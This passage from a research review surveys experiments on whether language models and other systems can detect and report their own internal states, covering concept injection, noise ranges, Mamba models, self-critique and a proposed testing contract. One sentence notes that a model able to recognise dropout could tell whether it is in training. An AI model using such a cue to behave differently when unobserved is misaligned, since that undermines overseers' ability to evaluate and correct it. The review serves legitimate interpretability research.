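Llama ranks first on the direct question and last when the prompt includes the document. With the document, it answered "yes" on 97% of sham trials but, judging by its accuracy, on only about 73% of trials with a planted concept, so planting a concept made "yes" less likely. The larger Qwen model was better than the smaller one at detection and worse at concept recovery, but the smaller one is a coding model, so even these two differ in more than size.

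The most informative prompt also differed by model. Qwen 32B's combined a poetic question with a history of human introspection, Qwen 72B's combined the direct question with Latin filler, and Llama's combined the vague question with a cheerful text about gardening. But in all three models, the signal weakened in the final layers.

Prompts can also explain why two teams reach different conclusions about the same model. Singh and colleagues found no detection in Qwen2.5 72B. *Latent Introspection* reports weak detection when the model gets only the direct question, but accuracies of 79% to 94% when the prompt also includes any of the paper's five documents.

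### Shiller's replication

Shiller published his much broader replication on 4 December 2026 for Eleos AI, a research organisation that studies the possible welfare of AI systems. He tested rival explanations and also examined how accurate answers relate to denials that come from a model's training to identify as an AI with no mental states to report. Such denials could hide an ability in one model family but not in another.

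Shiller is sceptical, though he considers the question open. His scepticism rests partly on the burden of proof. He does not assume that current training methods produce introspection, so he thinks a simpler explanation that fits the results should prevail. Someone who considers introspection a likely by-product of training would give the same results more weight.

### What ten models learned about their own accuracy

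Training models to predict their own success has given more consistent results. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten public models to predict, before answering a factual multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. The models' confidence tracked their accuracy on questions similar to the training data, but on other subjects it tracked how strongly their probabilities favoured a single option.

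Yax and colleagues found that models' confidence reports came to track consistency early in training, and that this carried over to new datasets, while accuracy tracking appeared later and did not carry over. They conclude that such training may not teach models to detect the errors they make confidently. For example, a model that gives a wrong answer a probability of 97% is highly consistent, so a confidence report based on consistency would also be high. Consistency is at least a property of the model's own processing, although anyone who can run the model could read it from the answer probabilities.

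### How much noise each model can take

Even a well-designed test can fail on a new model if the disturbance is too weak to notice or strong enough to impair the model generally. Fornasiere and colleagues measured the useful range of strengths for eight models from six families. The lower limit is the highest strength before a model's guesses about which of two sentences the researchers had disturbed began to differ from chance. The upper limit is the highest strength at which the model still answered at least 95% of easy questions about the sentences. The table gives noise as a standard deviation and dropout as a rate.

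| Model | Range for noise | Range for dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.001–0.004 | 0.10–0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.003–0.010 | 0.06–0.46 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.006–0.014 | 0.14–0.68 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.009–0.04 | 0.012–0.52 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.02–0.08 | 0.26–0.66 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.05–0.10 | 0.10–0.46 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.10–0.22 | 0.18–0.54 |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 0.14–0.27 | 0.36–0.86 |

Seed-OSS begins to detect noise only at about 0.14, 35 times the level at which Mistral Small nears its limit. At 0.14, Seed-OSS would be near chance and Mistral Small would be well past the point where it starts to get easy questions wrong. Noise settings don't carry over even within a family, since the range for Qwen3 32B starts where the range for Qwen3 14B ends.

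Dropout rates carry over between models much better than noise levels do, and a rate of 0.4 falls within all eight ranges. This is probably because dropout removes a proportion of whatever activations a network has, while the same amount of noise can be large relative to one network's activations and negligible relative to another's. Vector strengths are similarly hard to carry over. The Prague researchers used 20 for Qwen 32B, 10 for Qwen 72B and 2.5 for Llama 70B.

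This matters for negative results across several model families, such as Ferrara's, which covered seven. His probes showed that the alterations left traces, but not that each alteration was in the range that the particular model could have reported.

The models also differed in how well they could tell noise from dropout within their ranges. Two Qwen models could already do so to some extent without examples. Most of the others learned the difference from labelled examples in the prompt, and many improved after just one. When Fornasiere and colleagues swapped the labels, the two Qwen models learned less well, as if they already associated the names with the right disturbances. A model that recognised dropout could tell whether it was in training, because some developers use dropout during training and switch it off afterwards.

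### Size

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compares Gemma 3 27B with Qwen3 235B on seven versions of Lindsey's prompt. Three versions produced no false alarms in either model: the original, one that invited the model to discuss another concept if it detected nothing, and one that falsely described injections as rare. Qwen detected more injections than Gemma with all three. Requiring a fixed answer format largely eliminated Gemma's detections but not Qwen's. Both models had more false alarms and fewer detections when the prompt didn't mention injections.

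The paper takes this as a sign that introspection is more robust in larger models. But these are single models from different developers, and Qwen3 235B is larger than Gemma only in total parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 22 billion parameters for each token, fewer than Gemma's 27 billion. If size is the cause, the benefit must come from the total number of parameters rather than from more computation per token.

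Llama 3.1 405B is larger by either measure, yet an online post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, reports no success under Lindsey's strict scoring rule. The post's leading explanation is that Anthropic's post-training creates an assistant character that makes introspection possible, while Llama's does not. The result is good evidence that size does not guarantee success on this test, but weaker evidence that Llama detects nothing. The strict rule also requires the model to name the injected concept, and in Lederman and Mahowald's experiment the same model detected injections without false alarms but seldom named the concept.

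The cleanest comparison of sizes comes from the small Llama models that Hahami, Sinha and Jain trained to locate altered sentences. Before training, accuracy rose slightly with size. After training, accuracy fell with size, and the smallest model did about twice as well as the largest. Larger models have more layers in which an injection can occur, so the same amount of training may cover each layer less well. A model with a billion parameters can still learn this task.

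These comparisons do not show that introspection generally grows with model size. To test this properly, researchers would need to compare models from one family with the same data and post-training at every size, find each model's useful range of strengths, and give every model the same prompts.

### State-space and hybrid models

In a state-space model such as Mamba, a concept can be in the residual stream at the current token or in the recurrent state that the model carries forward. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) adapts the Jacobian lens to read both. The paper studies three generations of Mamba, the transformer Pythia, and Nemotron 3.5, an Nvidia hybrid that combines Mamba layers with attention and mixture-of-experts layers.

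In one example, Mamba-2 received a question about the northern border of the U.S. state where the Space Needle stands. The prompt never names Seattle, but the lens detected "Seattle" in the recurrent state from the word "Needle" to the end of the question. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the lens's top 100 words while the model read "its northern border" and came back at the end. So the recurrent state can preserve an idea when the residual stream no longer shows it.

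The lens could read only a few words from the state at once. As the models read a list of 80 words, an average of 7.5 earlier words appeared among the lens's top five predictions in at least one layer for Mamba-1, 6.7 for Mamba-2, 5.9 for Mamba-3 and 3.1 for Nemotron. The lens may miss much of what the state holds. It found only 2.1 words in Pythia's residual stream, but a transformer also has a cache of every earlier token, which this lens does not read.

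Wang and Reid then injected words into each location and began the model's reply with a claim to have detected an injected word. They counted a trial as successful if the model's most likely next token was that word.

| Model | Design | Injected into the residual stream | Injected into the recurrent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | Transformer | 2 of 99 | None to inject into |
| Mamba-1 2.8B | State-space | 0 of 99 | 0 of 99 |
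| Mamba-2 2.7B | State-space | 0 of 99 | 4 of 99 |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | State-space | 6 of 101 | 49 of 101 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | Hybrid | 0 of 99 | 93 of 99 |

Nemotron's score shows that a word placed in its recurrent state can appear in its report. It doesn't show that Nemotron detected the injection, because the experimenters had already supplied the "yes". The lens also selects the injected patterns for their effect on words, so the injection may just have made Nemotron more likely to say the word, as in Lindsey's "love" example.

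Another experiment in the study gives some reason to suspect this. Wang and Reid replaced one concept with another while a model answered a question about the original concept. If the question asked for Einstein's first name and they replaced Einstein with Newton, the right answer would become "Isaac". With their most effective method, the models often printed the new concept itself, such as "Newton". The edit could put a word into the output without making the concept available for reasoning.

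The table also can't be used to rank architectures, because the models differ in size, data and ability, and transformers in other studies have named injected concepts far more often than Pythia did here. Another of the study's tests suggests that architecture is not the main obstacle. When Qwen3.6 27B was told to focus on a concept, the concept appeared in the lens on 38% of trials, compared with 7% without the instruction. The instruction did not help any of the three Mamba generations or Pythia, a transformer. Size or training would explain that pattern better than the presence of attention.

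Nobody seems to have tested a state-space model with Lindsey's yes-or-no question and sham trials. The available Mamba models would be poor subjects because they have only been pretrained, and Gemma's base model could not answer that question usefully, though its post-trained version could. A fair test needs a Mamba model with the same post-training as a comparable transformer.

### Looped, mixture-of-experts and diffusion models

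Wang and Reid also tested two looped transformers, Ouro and Huginn, in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026). They could read concepts in both models with the lens, and changing those concepts changed the models' outputs. Huginn scored highest of the three models compared, at 98%, on a test of whether an edited concept reached its answer. This test again measures steering, not detection.

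Where an edit works depends on how the model loops. Chen, Liu and Shao found that Ouro recognises concepts mainly when they are planted in the final loop. This may be because later loops could restore the original content after an early edit, removing the concept before the model reports on it. Huginn receives the prompt again on every loop and its output depends on this repeated input, so a planted concept has to compete with fresh copies of the text.

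Among models that depart from the standard design, mixture-of-experts models have the best record, because Qwen3 235B detected injections without false alarms in the comparison with Gemma. But they are still transformers, and the experimenters planted concepts in the shared residual stream. No published test checks whether such a model can report which experts it has just used, although the experts are what distinguish it from a standard transformer. *Latent Introspection* suggests examining whether a few experts carry most of the detection signal, but its experiments did not include a mixture-of-experts model.

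No one seems to have tested self-report in diffusion language models. Researchers could plant a concept during one revision step, remove it, and ask the model about it at a later step. A standard model passes only the words of its draft from one step to the next, so a better subject would be the network that Jo and colleagues built, which also passes on hidden states.

### Systems that monitor themselves without language

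Some systems built to predict their own failures read no internal state. In *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems* (2014), Peng Zhang and colleagues trained a separate program to estimate from a picture alone how well a vision system would do on it. Such a program can learn that blurred pictures cause trouble. But damaging the vision system after this training would not change the program's predictions, because the program examines only the picture.

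A classifier that abstains can base that decision on a single internal number. Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), had an image classifier decline to answer when its highest category probability fell below a threshold, which they set to keep errors under a chosen rate. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the classifier declined about 40% of the pictures, and the right category was missing from its top five for 2% of the rest. This method is much like the alarm that Singh and colleagues imagined for large activations.

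That number is misleading when the network is confidently wrong. A classifier that gives "loaf" a probability of 0.8 for a picture of a brick will not abstain. In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, Charles Corbière and colleagues (2019) trained a small additional network to estimate the probability that the classifier gave to the *true* category, which would be low in this case. The additional network is in effect a probe on the classifier's last hidden layer, so it has access to more than the final scores.

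*Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, 2006) describes a different kind of self-model, a four-legged robot's model of its own body. The robot started without a plan of how its parts fitted together. It made a movement, recorded the readings from its tilt and joint sensors, and generated several candidate models of its body that could explain them. It then chose a movement for which those models predicted different results, and used the outcome to improve them. After several rounds, it used the best model to work out how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the same process produced a new model and a different gait.

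The robot's model describes its body, the first item on McCarthy's list, and not its computation, so the robot could not have detected a fault in the program that compared the models. But it did use an internal state to choose its movements. That state was the disagreement between its candidate models, which measured the robot's remaining uncertainty about its body.

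## Writing a self-monitoring procedure that names no architecture

The four-legged robot monitored the disagreement between its body models, an abstaining classifier monitors its highest probability, and Soar monitors its own failure to choose. These systems share no components, but each detects a condition inside itself and changes what it does next. Engineers can describe this behavior and test for it without naming an architecture. They can't say in advance which numbers hold the state in a system they haven't seen, or how to change those numbers, but they can sometimes give a rule for finding them.

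### Monitoring and control

In *Metamemory*, the psychologists Nelson and Narens (1990) describe self-monitoring without mentioning hardware. They divide the mind of someone learning a list of words into two levels. The object level does the learning, and the meta level holds a model of how the learning is going. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta level, where it updates the model. Control is the flow down, which starts, continues or stops the learning. They compare monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking. Speaking gives the speaker no information about the other end, so control needs monitoring as well.

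Nelson and Narens call a mechanism "spylike" if it has information about a system but no control over it. A program that logs its own states but never acts on the log is spylike in this sense.

Some researchers treat people's reports about themselves as readings from an imperfect instrument, and study where those reports go wrong. The errors can be large. In one experiment, students studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, and then recalled 49%. People also judge how easy an item will be to learn, how well they have learned it, and whether they know something they can't currently recall, and these judgements are not highly correlated. A self-monitoring procedure therefore has to name one target state, because success with that state is weak evidence about any other.

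### A contract in six lines

Suppose a delivery cart receives a written instruction naming one of four loading bays, A to D. It stores the destination and then drives there, but faults sometimes change what it has stored. This example and all its numbers are invented. A contract for monitoring the stored destination could have six lines:

1. **Target state:** the internal value that determines which bay the cart will drive to.
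2. **Permitted report:** one letter from A to D, given before the cart moves.
3. **Reference for the truth:** the bay that experimenters have planted or, on sham trials, the bay in the instruction.
4. **False-alarm limit:** on sham trials, the cart names a wrong bay no more than 2% of the time.
5. **Rival to beat:** an observer who has read the instruction and knows which trials are altered, but cannot see inside the cart.
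6. **Action:** if the reported bay differs from the instruction, the cart reads the instruction again before driving.

The second line makes the third easier to apply, because general damage alone is unlikely to make the cart name the right letter. A cart that reports only "something changed" could be reacting to such damage, so experimenters would need Ferrara's matched random changes as a control.

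The cart may raise at most three false alarms in 400 sham trials. If its true false-alarm rate were 2%, the chance of raising three or fewer would be under 5%. On altered trials, the observer can rule out the bay named in the instruction and guess among the other three, which would be right 33% of the time. To clearly beat that over 400 trials, the cart needs at least 150 correct reports.

### Three carts under one contract

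One cart uses a rule-based planner, one a recurrent controller and one a transformer. All six lines of the contract are the same for all three. The table lists the entries that engineers must fill in separately for each cart.

| Filled in anew | Rule-based planner | Recurrent controller | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as the state | A memory entry labelled "destination" | A pattern in the 256 numbers it carries forward | A pattern in the residual stream |
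| How to alter it | Overwrite the entry | Replace one bay's pattern with another's | Replace one bay's pattern with another's |
| Where | In working memory, before planning starts | In the carried state, after the instruction ends | In layer 18 of 40, at the instruction's tokens |
| How strongly | No setting needed | 1.2 times the usual difference between bays | 3 times the usual difference between bays |
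| How to read the report | The program prints the entry | An added output scores the four letters | The likeliest letter after a fixed question |

Before using these entries, the engineers check that they have found the right state. They alter it and see where the cart goes.

| Invented results | Planner | Recurrent controller | Transformer | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives to the planted bay | 100% | 96% | 93% | 90% |
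| Correct reports on 400 altered trials | 400 | 292 | 236 | At least 150 |
| False alarms on 400 sham trials | 0 | 2 | 11 | At most 3 |

The transformer names the planted bay 59% of the time but fails because it raises too many false alarms. Its engineers might fix this by letting it answer "unsure", but they would then have to write a new contract and run new trials.

Passing the contract shows that information gets from the state to the report. It does not show what kind of process produced the report, or that the system meets Singh and colleagues' condition of second-order computation. The planner, for example, passes because a programmer wrote a print command, much like the one in Maes's rule-based program.

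The sixth line is worded the same for every cart, but its effects differ. The planner overwrites the faulty entry when it rereads the instruction. The recurrent controller blends the new reading into a state that still contains the fault. The transformer keeps the altered activations in its cache, where later tokens can still attend to them unless an engineer clears the cache. In Nelson and Narens's terms, control gives the cart no information about whether it has worked, so the cart must report its destination again after rereading.

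How strict the false-alarm limit should be depends on what the cart does after an alarm. Suppose faults affect 10 of every 10,000 deliveries. A cart that catches 73% of them and has a 2% false-alarm rate would stop for about 7 real faults and 200 false alarms. That is acceptable if stopping means rereading one line of text, but not if it means calling a technician. The calculation is the same for all three carts.

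### Rules in place of settings

A setting such as "3 times the usual difference" is useless for another network, but the rule that produced it may still work. The engineers could instead specify the weakest alteration that sends a cart to the planted bay on 90% of trials. Fornasiere and colleagues used this kind of rule to set their upper limits on noise, and the same rule produced limits that differed almost seventyfold across eight models.

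The procedure can also give a rule for choosing where to make the alteration, instead of naming the place. Engineers could try every place where a system carries information forward and keep the one where an alteration most reliably changes the system's behaviour. In Wang and Reid's tests, a procedure written only for residual streams would have given Nemotron a score of zero, although the model named nearly every word planted in its recurrent state. The engineers would have to choose the place on one set of trials and test it on another, because picking the best of many places inflates the score.

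The search can fail, as it did for one model when Wang and Reid also edited recurrent states to redirect the answers to two-step questions. One method redirected 19 of 90 answers in Mamba-3 and 7 of 90 in Mamba-1, while a control edit redirected 1 of 90 in each. In Mamba-2, a related method redirected only 1 of 90, although their lens could read that model's state well. Reading a state well does not ensure that it can be changed cleanly, and without a clean change there is no ground truth.

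A search based on behaviour can also find a copy of a fact that the model's report doesn't depend on. For example, Claude keeps two counts of a line's length, and altering the one it uses to place the line break would change its behaviour but not its report. Claude would then fail the contract even if its reports were accurate in ordinary use.

Ferrara's framework is close to a general procedure, because it can be added to existing benchmarks without changing their questions or scoring. But some of the parts it alters, such as residual-stream sites and attention heads, do not exist in a rule-based planner. He tested only standard transformers without mixture-of-experts layers, and he tuned the strength of the changes at each site for only two of them.

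His results also show that the permitted form of report matters, because a contract that allowed only "yes" or "no" would have missed the information in Qwen2.5 7B's stated confidence.

### Is there one kind of thing to monitor?

Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, give philosophical support to the idea of a general procedure. They define introspection as any process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. They then ask how an engineer might add such a process to a simple mind that lacks it. The process could be direct, like a mercury thermometer measuring the temperature outside, or indirect, like a weather app reporting it. Its output could resemble a sensation or a belief, and its workings could be fixed or modifiable by the system. A system could also have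 several such processes, and Kammerer and Frankish suggest that independent monitors might suit machines that have to withstand attacks.

The same paper gives reasons to doubt that one procedure will suit every system. It says that what makes a form of introspection efficient depends on the system, and that different systems may sort their states in different ways. It describes an imaginary creature that represents its states only as abilities. A person would be aware of believing that a card's PIN is 3336, but this creature would be aware only of being able to pay and withdraw money. A cart like that might report which bays it could unload at, and have no state that corresponds to "stored destination".

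In *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, Stoljar objects that their definition is too broad to pick out a subject of study. He compares research based on it to a "science of Tuesdays", since learning about a hundred things that happen on Tuesdays gives no insight into the next one. He also invents "bistrospection", the process by which any system represents local restaurants. The term covers both a person searching on a phone and aliens who mistake a restaurant for a fuel store, and understanding how one does it doesn't help explain how the other does.

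If Stoljar is right, a procedure's success on planners and transformers would give little reason to expect success on a third design. This is a serious problem for predictions about untested systems, but a smaller one for the contract. We can test both mercury and electronic thermometers by comparing their readings with a known temperature, without assuming that the two work alike, though each new kind of thermometer still needs its own test.

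Stoljar's own definition covers only conscious states and only processes distinct from those a system uses to learn about others. A functional test cannot use the first restriction. The fifth line of the contract partly captures the second, because an observer who relies on the instruction cannot match a cart that reads its own state.

Scoring is the easiest part to share across architectures. *Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023), a reply to Kammerer and Frankish, proposes comparing people, animals and machines with the methods psychologists use to measure self-knowledge. These methods try to separate introspective ability from a general tendency to answer one way and from skill at the underlying task. They also don't require language. Researchers have tested monkeys and dolphins with bets that reward the animal only if it declines when it is unsure.

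### Procedures that consist of an instruction

"Check your answer for mistakes" and "state how confident you are" are also self-monitoring procedures, and they run on any language model without changes. They specify what to report but not which internal state the report should come from. Another copy of the model reading the same transcript could always give the same report, so it is more useful to ask whether the model draws on something it has already computed about its answer or only judges the words again when asked.

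There is good evidence that stated confidence draws on a stored result. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports a confidence signal in Gemma 3 27B at the line break right after its answers to trivia questions. That token can't receive information from later text, so the network computes the signal before anyone asks for a rating. When the researchers replaced the activations there with those from a low-confidence question, Gemma's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the text stayed the same. Blocking the rating's access to the question and answer changed no more ratings than a control did, while blocking its access to the line break changed about twice as many.

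The signal carries information beyond the probabilities behind the answer. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Altering the position that produces the answer's first word had no effect on confidence. Gemma seems to evaluate how well the finished answer fits the question, and would presumably evaluate someone else's answer the same way. Its rating therefore reflects a real internal state, which is a judgement of the answer rather than a record of how Gemma produced it. The main findings also held in two other transformers, Qwen2.5 7B and, with some differences, the reasoning model Magistral Small.

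Self-checking uses the same signal but reveals less of it. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged whether each answer was right, and then answered again. It flagged 32% of its wrong answers as wrong, along with 2% of its right ones. Since 75.5% of its first answers were right, roughly five in six of the answers it flagged were actually wrong. Answering again raised its accuracy to 79.2%.

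A probe on Gemma's activations at the line break predicted which of its wrong answers Gemma would reject, with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best prediction from its stated confidence and other outputs. The probe also weakly predicted which changed answers would be right (0.614), while those outputs did not (0.475). An engineer who can read activations could therefore choose when to ask for a second attempt somewhat better than someone who can read only the model's verdict, though the advantage is modest.

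Self-critique also depends on whose mistake the model takes it to be. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. When a user claimed that 1 + 1 = 3, one model corrected it, but when the same claim stood in its own reply, it simply stopped. Tsui measured this as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

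A model that corrected 80% of users' errors but 28% of its own would have a blind spot of 65%, because its correction rate is 65% lower for its own errors. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. The models had the knowledge to correct these errors, so a failed self-check does not show that a model lacks the information.

Tsui had inserted these errors into the replies, so the models could not inspect any earlier computation that had produced them. When errors the models had made themselves were presented as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The blind spot therefore explains only a small part of why models miss the mistakes they make naturally.

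If self-critique drew on a model's memory of writing a text, the model should review the text better in the same conversation than in a fresh one that contains only the finished text. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026; not the Song who led the privileged-access study) compared the two using Claude Opus 4.6 and 150 planted errors. On a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct, the same-conversation review scored 27.1% and the fresh one 28.6%, which is not a significant difference. A second review in the same conversation scored only 21.7%. The evidence is weak because the errors were planted and Song had to discard one set of records, but the results don't suggest that having written the text helped.

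Instructions to describe one's own habits do worse. In *Strangers to Themselves*, when models were given only an abstract description of the test, their predictions of their own behaviour had a correlation of just 0.04 with what they did. With the exact questions, the correlation was 0.24. Most of their predictive accuracy came from the prompt. When Xiao and colleagues repeated their comparison without special training, models again had no consistent advantage in predicting their own correctness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* remains the main contrary result.

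A new language model can follow these instructions without any adjustment, but they may not measure the same thing in each model. Stated confidence is the only self-report whose internal pathway anyone has traced in several models.

### A test of portability

A fair test would fix the procedure before applying it to an architecture that was not used to develop it. One team could develop the contract on transformers and publish it with its search rules, numbers of trials and pass marks. A second team would then run it on, say, a Mamba model with full post-training, using the search rules to find settings without changing the rules themselves.

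The second team would also need two comparison versions of the new system. They would train one to report the target state, as Ferrara did with a copy of Qwen. In the other, they would restore the original state just before asking for the report, so the alteration could not affect the answer. The team could then tell a faulty procedure from a system that lacks the ability.

| Result on the new architecture | Conclusion |
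|---|---|
| The search finds no alteration that changes behaviour | The procedure does not apply to this system as written |
| The trained version fails | Either the training failed or the procedure cannot recognise good reports here |
| The restored version passes | Something other than the internal state is producing correct reports |
| The trained version passes, and the restored and ordinary versions fail | The procedure works here, but the ordinary system does not report this state |
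| The trained and ordinary versions pass, and the restored version fails | The procedure works here, and so does the system's self-report |

A pass on Mamba would extend the result to one more kind of language model, but a pass on the planner or the recurrent controller would be stronger evidence that the procedure generalizes, because they have much less in common with the systems used to write it.

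No published study seems to have run this test. Wang and Reid came closest, but they adapted their word-planting method to recurrent states in the same study instead of settling the method before trying it on a new design.
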